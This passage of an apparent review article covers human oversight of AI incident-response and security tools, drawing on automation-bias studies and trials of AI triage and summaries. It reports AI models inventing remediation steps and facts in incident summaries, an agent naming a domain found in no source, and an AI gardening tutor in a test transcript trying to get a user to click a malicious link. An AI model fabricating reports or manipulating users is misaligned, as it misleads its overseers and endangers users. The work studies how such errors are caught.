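| Dry run | Dead commands and missing values | Steps that are unsafe only under heavy load | *StepFly* replayed past incidents, but on guides that engineers had already corrected |
| Expiry date | Pages that nobody has reviewed for a long time | A system change the day after a review | None |
| Source link for each step | Old sources and steps from another system | A genuine command that no longer works | *FixItFlow* ties commands to engineers' comments, but nobody compared guides with and without links |
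| Owner approval | Missing preconditions and steps that do not fit | Mistakes that a busy owner overlooks | AWS reviewers caught a wrong step, but nobody counted the ones they missed |

D'Antonio and Xie write that human review kept all incorrect information out of the AWS runbooks. They mention no independent check of the approved text, so their results would not have shown any errors that reviewers overlooked. A team could measure how often reviewers miss errors by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many the owners find.

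TSG Mentor, a model-based tool from Mao and colleagues that checks guides, found 78% of the faults that people had marked in the 92 guides. 85% of its warnings were correct, so it would raise about 14 false alarms for every 100 faults. That would make it useful for a first review. However, because it uses only the text of the guide, it can flag a query that lacks a time range but can't detect that a server now does a different job.

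Someone has to compare the runbook with the running system to find that kind of error. Engineers in the AWS trial suggested having the agent do this regularly. Searching the runbooks whenever a developer renames a server or rewords a log message would take less work. At the shop, a search for "payment session expired" on the day the wording changed would have found the stale step, whereas a yearly expiry date might have left it in place for months.

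Repair steps are the hardest to check. *StepFly* mostly reads logs and other data and leaves repairs to people, so its results provide little evidence about steps that restart servers or move customers. The shop could safely rehearse the search for slow queries on its live system, but it would need a realistic copy of the database to find out that rebuilding the index blocks new orders.

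## People given a wrong diagnosis by a machine: nurses, pilots and plant operators

Source links, approval steps and expiry dates work only if somebody notices that the machine is wrong. Researchers can measure how often people notice by giving them a mixture of correct and deliberately wrong advice and comparing their answers with those of people who get no advice. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with on-call engineers handling a real or simulated outage. The closest is a trial with professional security analysts, who were sorting suspicious emails rather than dealing with a breach. Most of the other evidence comes from nursing students, airline pilots and students running a simulated life-support system.

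### Security analysts and a queue of 25 emails

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees report as possible phishing. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 analysts who took part came from outside the company. Each judged whether 25 real emails were malicious, using screenshots, the message text and any attachments.

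A control group of 52 analysts worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short written justification, with the emails it classified as malicious placed first in the queue. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some. To make an attack look safe, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a justification the agent had written for a similar but harmless email. A fake message from Microsoft 365, for example, got the justification written for a real one. Every queue contained one attack that the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged. The analysts with AI knew roughly how reliable it was: 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

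| The agent's verdict | Analysts correct without AI | Analysts correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", and right | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", but wrong | 52% | 46% |
| "Not malicious", and right | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", but wrong | 83% | 54% |

The last row is the most worrying. Without AI, 17% of analysts missed the attack. When the AI gave a wrong verdict, 46% missed it, even though they had the same evidence and knew that one in 20 of the AI's verdicts was wrong.

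Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect on analysts' mistakes. Bono concludes that analysts were not accepting these verdicts without checking, but there is too little data to support that. Each analyst saw only one such email, and the rough 95% interval for the difference in mistake rates runs from 13 percentage points lower with AI to 25 points higher. The analysts with AI did spend 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group, which suggests that they investigated the flagged ones properly. They may have been less careful with emails the agent labelled harmless.

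The comparison also mixes the effect of the AI's verdicts with the effect of queue order. The analysts with AI saw the wrongly cleared attack after the flagged emails, while the control group could see it anywhere in the queue, so some of the 29-point difference may come from the order. Results from the group that had the same order but no verdicts could separate the two effects, but Bono's table of mistakes compares only the other two groups.

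Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono argues that the trial supports this, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. But the analysts caught more than half of the attacks the agent had cleared. Suppose the agent flags 80 of 100 attacks, the lower of the two success rates Bono considers. Analysts who see only those 80 will confirm 88% of them, or about 70. If they also review the emails the agent cleared, they will catch 54% of the other 20, for a total of about 81. Whether catching 11 more attacks is worth the analysts' time depends on how many harmless emails they have to read to find them.

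The headline results are 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute and a 77% improvement in a combined accuracy score, but they are for an agent that makes no mistakes and closes the harmless emails itself. With more attacks in the queue and an agent that is right about 80% of the time, the speedup falls to 3.1 times.

Other studies of security staff show less about wrong advice. In a trial of Dropzone AI's investigation tool, described in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 participants each investigated two alerts, with or without the tool. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* reports a 22–29% gain in accuracy, but that figure reflects the tool's performance on those two alerts and doesn't show what analysts do when it misleads them. *ARGUS* (2026) reports on-call engineers' opinions of AI-written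 diagnoses, but from interviews with only six engineers. Google's study of 18 security analysts, summarised in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), concerned the quality of incident summaries.

Two smaller studies suggest that people rely on AI more when the problem is hard. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people looked for phishing or network intrusions with the help of a language model. They did better with the model, and still did better when they worked alone again, but they relied on it more in complex cases. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports that people with a model did better on routine tasks but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones, such as choosing a defence against a previously unknown flaw. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls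 experiments on how trust signals affect analysts' decisions "scant".

### Nursing students and a red bar

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in a much larger study than is usual in this field. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes marking the relevant data, both, or neither.

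*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The researchers had chosen cases on which the algorithm did well, badly or somewhere in between.

Performance can be more than 100% worse because the researchers measured how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that, without AI, nurses give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. If they do 100% worse, the gap disappears and both groups get the same average rating. At 120% worse, the gap is −0.6, so on average the nurses worry more about the patients who aren't emergencies.

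The misleading predictions did the most damage in cases that nurses found easy without the machine. The participants didn't reliably recognise when it was wrong. The researchers believe the prediction changed how people read the rest of the data, and they don't think laziness explains the failure.

Adding the notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the marked data contradicted the prediction. The algorithm's recommendation appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away" (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). An AI summary of an outage often has a similar design, with a headline diagnosis above a list of supporting log lines. A responder may well take in the headline first and read the lines as support for it.

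The researchers add that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But their study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to say much about experts. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites another study, of 223 doctors and nurses who judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. In that study, staff with longer experience were less likely to follow wrong AI advice.

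The Ohio State experiment is probably the research mentioned in the Incident Fest discussion. InfoQ doesn't name the study but reports that J. Paul Reed described large benefits from correct AI diagnoses and large harm from misleading ones, which fits. Beth Adele Long's remark that bad predictions hurt more than good ones help also fits, and Woods co-founded Adaptive Capacity Labs, the consultancy where Long works. If it is the same study, a claim that reliability engineers repeat as a general finding about diagnosis is based largely on nursing students rating patients.

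### Pilots who remembered signs of a fire

Psychologists began to study this problem in aviation in the 1990s, after airliners gained computers that could detect faults and alert the crew to them. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which some of the automation failed. In one event, an engine fire message appeared while the engine's other instruments showed nothing wrong.

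Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. About two thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none.

These false memories matter for post-incident reviews because companies count on responders to correct a model's draft. A responder who followed a wrong summary may sincerely remember evidence for it. At the online shop, she might recall a warning on the payment company's status page and approve a draft that mentions one. The saved telemetry is a better check on that claim than her memory.

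Mosier and colleagues also told some of the pilots that they would have to justify their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt personally accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the work with professional two-person crews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). The crews made the same kinds of errors as pilots flying alone, and the false memories of a fire persisted. Neither training about automation bias nor display prompts to verify what the automation reported had a measurable effect. This is discouraging for companies that rely on a second approver, or on a line of text asking engineers to check AI output.

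Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simplified flying task, some with an automated aid and some without. The students knew that the instruments were always right. When the aid did not report an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, while those without it noticed the same events 97% of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in 65% of cases, even though the instruments contradicted it.

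### Fault diagnosis in a simulated spacecraft

The task closest to an on-call engineer's comes from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin. Their simulator, AutoCAMS, models a spacecraft's life-support system. The operator keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits and finds and repairs faults such as a leak or a blocked valve. An automated aid names the likely fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by opening the right readings, and the software records which ones they open. The participants were mostly students, although this work is usually described as research on plant operators.

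Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to use the system. Half saw the aid make mistakes during training, while the others only heard that it might. Those who had seen mistakes checked significantly more of the readings, but still fewer than they needed to verify each diagnosis. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, a minority of participants followed it, and they tended to be the ones who had checked least.

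This suggests that teams should let engineers see an AI tool fail before they depend on it. But more checking isn't always enough. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reports later experiments in which participants went wrong in three ways. Some skipped readings that would have exposed the mistake. Others saw the contradiction and explained it away. A third group opened every necessary reading but didn't take in what the readings showed.

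A company can detect the first of these from an audit log, which records whether the responder opened the trace. The other two look the same in the log as a proper check.

Newer research supports the idea that experiencing failures changes people's behaviour, though less than it should. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times. Participants could then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, and earned 50 cents for each one it drew correctly.

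| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the success rate they had seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is 50 cents times the share of successes. It is only a rough benchmark, because participants wrote their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to. Still, the tool's value fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by only six. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Bids measure willingness to use a tool, so they don't show whether people who have watched it fail are better at spotting its next mistake.

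Tajima found a similarly weak response in data from three earlier experiments, in which 3,502 people predicted whether participants in speed dating would want to meet again. In one experiment, people agreed with 64.2% of a model's predictions when it was right half the time, and with 66.4% when it was right 80% of the time. Across all three, an extra ten percentage points of accuracy raised agreement by only about two percentage points. People can agree with a model because they reached the same conclusion themselves, so agreement overstates how much they rely on it. Still, these figures give little reason to expect users to notice on their own that a tool has become unreliable and adjust.

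### Two language-model studies with different results

The older aids gave short, fixed messages. Language models also give reasons, which could make a mistake easier to spot or more persuasive. Two experiments from 2026 seem to have produced conflicting results on this.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could improve on a model's answers to questions where its confidence was low. The questions ranged from reading comprehension and science to spotting a deceptive AI assistant. The participants were paid, non-expert online workers. Some answered alone, while 46 others first saw the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each.

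Among people who saw the model's suggestions, 77% adopted one when its main answer was right, and 61% did when it was wrong. Despite this apparent overreliance, the suggestions did not make people less accurate on questions where the main answer was wrong. People with suggestions got 24.6% of these questions right, compared with 19.3% for people working alone, a difference that could be chance. The questions were so hard that most people would have been wrong anyway, and the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct.

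Measuring the harm from wrong advice therefore requires knowing how people would have answered without it, not just how often they agreed with it. The security analysts adopted a wrong "not malicious" verdict less often, in 46% of cases, but their accuracy fell by 29 percentage points because most of them could have found the attack on their own.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that people sometimes fixed on the first suggestion and dismissed the second, even when the second was right. This pattern would be highly relevant to ranked lists of causes if it held up, but it comes from a handful of questions. An experiment that shuffled the order of the suggestions would test it better.

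The second study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), found much better checking. It had 66 law students review debt cases. In a default judgment, a court rules for the creditor because the debtor never responded, so the reviewer must check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. Half of the students' reviews came with recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which judged seven requirements per case.

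Students using the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The assistant was wrong on roughly 7% of the requirements, and the students caught most of those mistakes. They accepted some that students working alone would have rejected, but the gains from the assistant's correct advice were larger. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although the differences were too small to rule out chance.

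Mistakes were easier to catch in the legal task for several reasons. When the assistant stated a fact, such as that the debtor had last paid on 4 December 2022, it quoted the relevant sentence and linked to the page. Separate software had already confirmed that the quotation was in the file, so a student could check the claim in seconds by reading one line. The nurses had no such line to read, because nothing in a patient's chart proves what will happen in the next few hours. The analysts had the original email, but the agent's justification described general features such as a professional layout, and Bono had picked justifications that did not obviously conflict with the email.

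The law students also knew how to do the work. They had 80 minutes of training with practice cases, followed a checklist and were right on 78–97% of decisions without AI. People can't correct a mistake if they don't know the answer and can't look it up. Xu and colleagues' participants were right on 43.5% of the questions the model got right and 19.3% of those it got wrong.

The mix of cases differed too. Xu and colleagues deliberately selected questions on which the model was unsure, and it was wrong on 62% of them, whereas Worledge and colleagues used ordinary court files. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most. Ease of checking is the most plausible candidate, because Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped when they reduced the work of checking an answer, for example by pointing to the right part of a long text. On tedious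 questions, where checking took more effort, people used the suggestion as a shortcut.

Xu and colleagues also tried hiding the model's overall answer and asking people about parts of the problem. The model split each question into smaller ones and gave people those it was unsure about. People relied less on its conclusions, but the smaller questions sometimes left out the main issue. In one transcript, an AI gardening tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An incident tool that asks an engineer to confirm five facts about payments could fail in the same way.

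### Does time pressure make people rely on the aid more?

There is less evidence than one might expect that a responder in a hurry will accept whatever the summary suggests, though many engineers assume this. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search X-ray images of luggage for forbidden items, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability.

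The shorter time limit made people less accurate, with or without an aid, in the experiment where the aid gave its advice before they looked at the image. When the advice came afterward, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people working alone. It didn't improve results in either experiment by making people follow a good aid more closely, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

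The order of events may be more useful to incident teams than the result about pressure. If the finding carries over, a tool could withhold its diagnosis for a minute while the responder looks at the main graphs. This would need its own test, because it would take up a minute of every incident and an outage produces far more than nine seconds' worth of evidence.

Everyone in the court study had ten minutes per case, so it can't show the effect of time pressure. Haste may still make unaided review worse. The court in Los Angeles, where staff have about four minutes per case, rejected none of a sample of 92 cases, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Students without AI rejected 73% of the cases with such defects, but they had a checklist as well as more time.

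### How accurate advice has to be

Whether an aid helps on average depends on how often it is right and on how strongly people respond when it is right or wrong. Let a be the share of cases in which the advice is correct. Let g be the gain in people's accuracy from correct advice, and l the loss from wrong advice, both compared with working alone. The average change in accuracy is then

a × g − (1 − a) × l

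This is positive only if

a > l / (g + l)

For the "not malicious" verdicts in Bono's trial, g is 21 percentage points (from 65% to 86%) and l is 29 (from 83% to 54%). The break-even accuracy is 29 / (21 + 29) = 58%. The agent was right in 95% of these verdicts, so analysts gained an average of 0.95 × 21 − 0.05 × 29 = 18.5 points. On this measure, the agent was very helpful despite the harm from its mistakes.

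The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. Correct "not malicious" verdicts save analysts from raising false alarms, while wrong ones lead them to miss attacks. Bono's scoring gave analysts four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email. With that weighting, the loss becomes 4 × 29 = 116 and the break-even accuracy rises to 116 / 137 = 85%, which the agent still meets. But if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, showing analysts these verdicts does more harm than good even at 95% accuracy. For many companies, a successful attack is far worse than 14 wasted investigations.

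The other assumptions also matter:

- Both effects are estimates from small groups. A rough 95% interval for g runs from 5 to 37 points. With l fixed at 29, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 44% to 85%.
- The cases on which the real agent makes mistakes may be harder than the ones Bono altered. If people would have been wrong on them anyway, as in Xu and colleagues' study, l is small and even poor advice does little damage.
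- The effects stay the same as the tool improves. In practice, people may check an accurate tool less, which would raise l.
- Time has no value. Advice that leaves accuracy unchanged but halves the work would count as useless.

The Ohio State figures give a break-even point between 59% and 69%, depending on which ends of the two ranges one combines. This range is only illustrative, because the figures describe the algorithm's best and worst predictions, and most fall in between.

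A formula in Tajima's paper shows what happens if people follow right and wrong advice equally often. Let R be the share of cases in which a person follows the aid, A the aid's accuracy and p the person's accuracy alone. The expected error rate is

R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

Without the aid, the error rate is 1 − p. Subtracting this from the error rate with the aid leaves R × (p − A), so the aid reduces errors only if it is more accurate than the person. Relying on it more makes the effect larger but doesn't change whether it is good or bad.

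People can beat this rule if they can tell good advice from bad, as Bono's analysts could to some extent. The agent's correct "not malicious" verdicts removed 60% of the mistakes the control group made (21 of 35 points), while its wrong ones turned 35% of the control group's correct answers into mistakes (29 of 83). The agent therefore needed to be right 58% of the time to break even, rather than the 70% it would have needed if correct and wrong verdicts had swayed analysts equally. The better people are at rejecting bad advice, the less accurate a tool needs to be, which is the practical reason to give them evidence they can check quickly.

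### What carries over to an outage

The break-even formula works for time as well as accuracy. The tool in the earlier example, which saves ten minutes when it is right and wastes 23 when it is wrong, has to be right in more than 23 / 33 = 70% of incidents to save time on average. On SREGym, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was just above that level in a quiet system and below it in a noisy one, so it would have saved time only in the quiet system. The ten-minute figure is invented, and newer models should do better, but a company can use its own numbers if it records how often the first diagnosis was wrong and how long people spent on it.

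The effect of a false all-clear is probably the most transferable finding. Bono's analysts investigated what the agent flagged and relaxed about what it cleared, and the students in Skitka and colleagues' study missed events that their aid did not mention. A summary that wrongly lists the database as healthy, or leaves it out, could do more damage than one with a doubtful suggestion at the top, because nobody has a reason to check the database.

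Outages also differ from these experiments in ways that should help responders recover from a wrong diagnosis. Nurses, analysts and law students answered without learning whether they were right. A responder who follows wrong advice and moves customers to a backup payment company soon sees that orders haven't recovered, so the advice usually delays her but doesn't decide the final outcome. This feedback is imperfect, since a restart can hide a fault that nobody has understood, but the pilots and students had nothing like it for most of their decisions. Many responders also know their own system far better than a student knows a simulator after a few hours.

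Rejecting a wrong diagnosis helps a responder less than it helps an analyst. An analyst who decides that "not malicious" is wrong has the right answer, because the only other option is "malicious", but a responder who rules out the payment company still has to work out that the database is the cause. She may keep a weak hypothesis because she has no other, and the experiments with two possible answers can't capture that.

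Companies could already test the effect of wrong summaries directly, using the simulated incidents that Uptime Labs and others run for training. Engineers could handle the same incident with a correct summary, a wrong one or none, and some could receive the summary only after investigating on their own for a few minutes. If a wrong summary cut correct diagnoses from 83% to 54%, as a wrong verdict did for Bono's analysts, a test with about 36 engineers in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

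## Eighteen security analysts checking AI summaries: Google's study

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had 18 security analysts at Google compare, edit and rate AI summaries of 50 real incidents. The company had already closed these incidents, so the setting was calmer than an outage. The model made the mistakes in these summaries itself, unlike the false verdicts that Bono planted among the phishing emails.

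### From a closed ticket to two sentences

A Google analyst who investigates an alert keeps notes in a ticket, then condenses them into a few sentences for the affected teams, auditors and lawyers, so a mistake can have legal consequences. Tickets are hard to summarize because analysts write down their hypotheses as they work, and a later note may contradict an earlier one.

The researchers took ten tickets from each of five categories: break-ins to cloud servers, machines hijacked to mine cryptocurrency, exposed passwords or keys, malware, and phishing. The tickets dated from 2022 and 2023, so a language model was unlikely to have helped with the original summaries. The researchers removed those summaries and gave the rest of each ticket to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times. The 18 analysts took part between July and December 2024, and 12 of them had at least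 ten years of experience.

| Part | Who took part | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 15 analysts | Chose between the original human summary and the AI summary | 211 comparisons |
| II | 15 analysts | Wrote a summary, starting from an AI draft or a blank space | 142 summaries, 75 of them from AI drafts |
| III | 13 analysts | Answered a survey about working with the drafts | 13 responses |
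| IV | 2 analysts who had not taken part before | Chose between the original human summary and the edited AI draft | 150 comparisons |

### What the model left out and made up

In the first part, the analysts read the ticket and then picked the better of two summaries, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human summary in 128 of the 211 comparisons, or 61%. The gap was widest for malware, where they chose the human summary 33 times out of 42. For phishing and cryptocurrency mining, they chose each about equally often.

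The analysts also explained each choice, and the researchers counted their complaints. Analysts objected to missing details in the AI summary in 73 comparisons (35%) and to factual errors in 89 (42%). They criticised the facts in the human summary in only nine (4%). On average, about four analysts judged each AI summary, so these shares of comparisons don't show exactly how many summaries were faulty. An analyst could also notice an error without mentioning it.

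| Kind of error | Claim in the AI summary | The analyst's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Invented remediation | The project's owner was working to improve security | The ticket contained nothing of the kind |
| Guessed attack route | A particular explanation of how a key had leaked | This was only a guess |
| Wrong outcome | Security software apparently blocked the malware before it ran | The first stage had run, and only the second was blocked |
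| Wrong person | A support engineer told the user to change their credentials | A security analyst had recommended this to the support engineer |

An invented remediation step could do lasting damage, because a manager who reads that the owner is already improving security has no reason to ask anyone to do it. The guessed attack route is harder to interpret, because the analyst's comment doesn't show whether the model made the guess or took it from the ticket. If it came from the ticket, the model presented someone's working hypothesis as a finding, as happened in the draft review at the online shop.

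Google's prompt probably caused some of the problems. Google asked the model to write two sentences for a junior colleague and avoid technical words, and experts then complained that technical details were missing. Google also asked what people were doing to resolve the incident and what the next steps were if it was still going on. All 50 incidents were over, but several of the invented statements would have answered those questions, such as a claim that a team was working with a manufacturer. The model invented these statements even though Google had instructed it to stick to facts and make no assumptions.

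The human summaries had flaws. In 87 comparisons, the analysts credited the AI summary with relevant details, many of which the human one lacked. One human summary omitted that the attacker had come in through a remote desktop connection and created several accounts. One analyst complained of "hallucinations" in a human-written summary, apparently mistaking it for the model's work.

### How much the analysts changed

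In the second part, each analyst received tickets they had not seen before, half with an AI draft and half with a blank space. For 44 of the 75 drafts (59%), the analysts reported correcting factual errors at least a little, up from 42% in the first part, perhaps because the researchers now asked about errors directly.

One edit shows how much a vague draft can leave out. The draft said that someone had tried to break into a cloud project, that the affected machine had been deleted and that the owner had been notified. The analyst added the name of the malware and the probable way in, a weak administrator password on a machine that accepted remote desktop connections. Without those facts, a reader could not tell which other machines to check.

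The researchers measured the edits by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. The median edit was 85 characters, or 27% of the draft. A quarter of the drafts changed by less than 1%. In a draft of median length, 349 characters, that is at most three characters, too few to insert the word "not" and a space.

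The untouched drafts may have been fine, or the analysts may have missed their faults. The analysts reported no factual corrections for 36% of the drafts and no added details for 23%, so it is plausible that a quarter had nothing to fix. To find out, someone would have had to check the untouched drafts against their tickets.

Editing a draft took an average of 250 seconds, and writing from scratch took 310. The difference is not statistically significant. If drafts had no effect on time, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Both figures include reading an unfamiliar ticket, which may have taken most of the time. An analyst who had just worked on the incident could skip that step, so the study is weak evidence of how much time a draft would save in practice.

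The analysts found editing easier than starting from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. In the survey afterwards, seven of the 13 respondents preferred working with drafts, five preferred to write alone and one had no preference. They split evenly on quality, with five on each side. Several disliked checking facts, and one wrote that when the model makes things up, correcting it takes longer than writing the whole summary. Another valued writing as a way of checking that the investigation made sense.

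### What the 77% preference measures

In the last part of the study, two further analysts compared each of the 75 edited drafts with the summary Google had on file. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), rated the two about equal in 17 and preferred Google's summary in 17. This preference for the edited drafts held for all five kinds of incident.

But the edited drafts had advantages besides the AI. People wrote the originals during ordinary work in 2022 and 2023, perhaps in a hurry. The analysts in the experiment had instructions listing what a good summary contains, and they knew that researchers would study the result. The fairest comparison would have been with the summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the second part, under the same conditions. Google had 67 of these, but the two judges never compared them with the edited drafts. Some or all of the preference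 could therefore come from the instructions and the setting.

Length may have helped too. The edited drafts had a median of 345 characters, compared with 264 for the originals. A longer summary can include more useful detail, but also more claims that could be wrong.

The two judges gave preferences but did not list the errors in each text, so their verdicts can't show how many of the model's mistakes remained after editing. *DeepFaith* (2026), a paper on AI-written reports about cyberattacks, cites the Google study as evidence that human involvement yields "more reliable results". The study found that readers preferred the results, but it did not show that they were more reliable.

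As a rough estimate from the complaints in the first part, analysts would have to remove about 90% of the factual errors in the AI drafts to bring them down to the human level. The AI summaries drew 89 complaints about facts and the human ones nine. The estimate assumes that each complaint stands for one error and that editing adds no new ones. In Bono's trial, analysts rejected 54% of the wrong "not malicious" verdicts. At that rate, the share of drafts with errors would fall from 42% to about 19%. Google's analysts may have done much better, because they had been asked to produce a correct text and had the notes to compare it with. Planting known errors in some of the drafts would have shown how many they caught.

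Analysts might check summaries better or worse in their ordinary work. One participant pointed out that an analyst who has handled the incident knows what happened and should spot an invented step quickly. But that analyst may also be tired and have other alerts waiting. Kramer and colleagues warn that fatigue could let errors through, and suggest that peers regularly review a sample of summaries, including some written without AI.

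### An earlier Google test with the opposite result

Google (2024) had already published a more favourable comparison. It showed security teams 50 summaries written by people and 50 written by a language model, without saying which were which, and the teams rated the model's 10% higher. Google also reported, based on 300 summaries, that drafting with the model took 51% less time.

Several things could explain the contrast, since the two tests used different rating methods and the earlier account doesn't name the model. One likely reason is that analysts in the later study had to read the ticket before judging, a step the earlier account doesn't mention. Someone who sees only the finished text can judge whether it is clear and seems complete, but can't tell that the project's owner never promised to improve anything. In the later study, analysts praised the model's readability in 29 comparisons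 but often preferred the human text anyway because of its facts.

The earlier work also found that when a ticket contained very little text, the model made up most of the summary. Google's software now leaves tickets of fewer than 200 tokens to people, a fix that requires no human review of AI summaries. An incident tool could apply the same rule in the first minutes of an outage, when there is little telemetry and a responder most wants an explanation.

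Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 experiments with a newer model. Current models would probably invent fewer remediation steps, but that wouldn't show how many of the remaining errors people catch. Most of the newer tests cover other tasks. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent investigated security alerts. It recognised 461 of 475 real attacks (97.1%) and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. The paper compares these results with the typical performance of human analysts, who did not judge the same cases, and it doesn't test whether a reader would notice the agent's mistakes.

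### Six analysts and 108 live tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports a field study that provides the closest newer evidence on how people use AI drafts in real work. Two doctoral students spent 14 months as analysts in a university's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its networks for attacks. They built an AI agent called the Companion, which looks up the evidence on an alert, gives a verdict and drafts the closing report. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts, most of them probably students, used it on 108 tickets they chose themselves.

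Google's model summarised an investigation that people had already done, while the Companion also did the investigating. An analyst reviewing the Companion's draft might therefore have looked at none of the evidence beforehand, just like an on-call engineer who opens an AI summary of the logs.

The analysts mostly either kept a draft nearly whole or rewrote it. They used 35 drafts word for word, parts of another 63, and no text from another ten. The researchers scored how closely each final report matched its draft, ignoring word order, and the median was 96.7%. A report written from scratch still scores about 50% because it mentions the same machines and addresses.

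A draft can score high without being accurate. Halfway through the study, the researchers offered a new default prompt that changed the report's layout but not the Companion's reasoning or tools. The median score was 69.8% for tickets under the old default and 94.2% under the new one. The two sets of tickets weren't identical, but the difference suggests that analysts often rewrote drafts because they disliked the format.

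They were more selective about the Companion's conclusions. They kept its verdict on 67% of tickets and its recommendation on 69%. Most of the changes made the incident seem less serious:

| The Companion's verdict | Tickets | How the analysts closed them |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | All 38 as benign |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 as benign, 12 as uncertain, 2 as malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 as malicious, 1 as uncertain, 7 as benign |

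The paper gives some of the numbers in this table, and the rest follow from its totals. The first row resembles the pattern in Bono's trial, where a false all-clear did the most harm. Most alerts are harmless, so all 38 verdicts may have been right. But if the Companion wrongly cleared an attack, these records wouldn't show it, because nobody independently checked the tickets.

On 26 tickets, the analysts deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. They sometimes had good reason. Fifteen of the alerts that the Companion labeled uncertain and the analysts closed as benign concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which let people on the internet reach a program on a private computer. The Companion treated each tunnel as unusual, but the analysts knew that students at this university routinely set them up. If the analysts don't write that reason down, a later reader will see a confident verdict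 and not know that the evidence in the ticket was inconclusive.

The analysts caught some errors. In one draft, the Companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its search results. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from. The researchers take this as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant, but the example involves only one analyst and one ticket. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, so they seldom asked such questions, although they could also inspect its searches without asking.

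Use of the Companion changed most when it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had looked up. In the previous four weeks, the analysts had used it on only three tickets, and one analyst had insisted on repeating its searches by hand. By the last four weeks of the study, they were using it on nearly half of the centre's tickets. A screenshot is quick to check, and the model cannot make it up because it comes from the source itself.

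But a screenshot proves only that the page exists. In another case, the Companion attributed a computer's traffic to a piece of malware that the alert had mentioned as background documentation. Nothing connected the malware to the computer, but the Companion still looked it up in VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious files. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine, and would have made a false conclusion look better supported.

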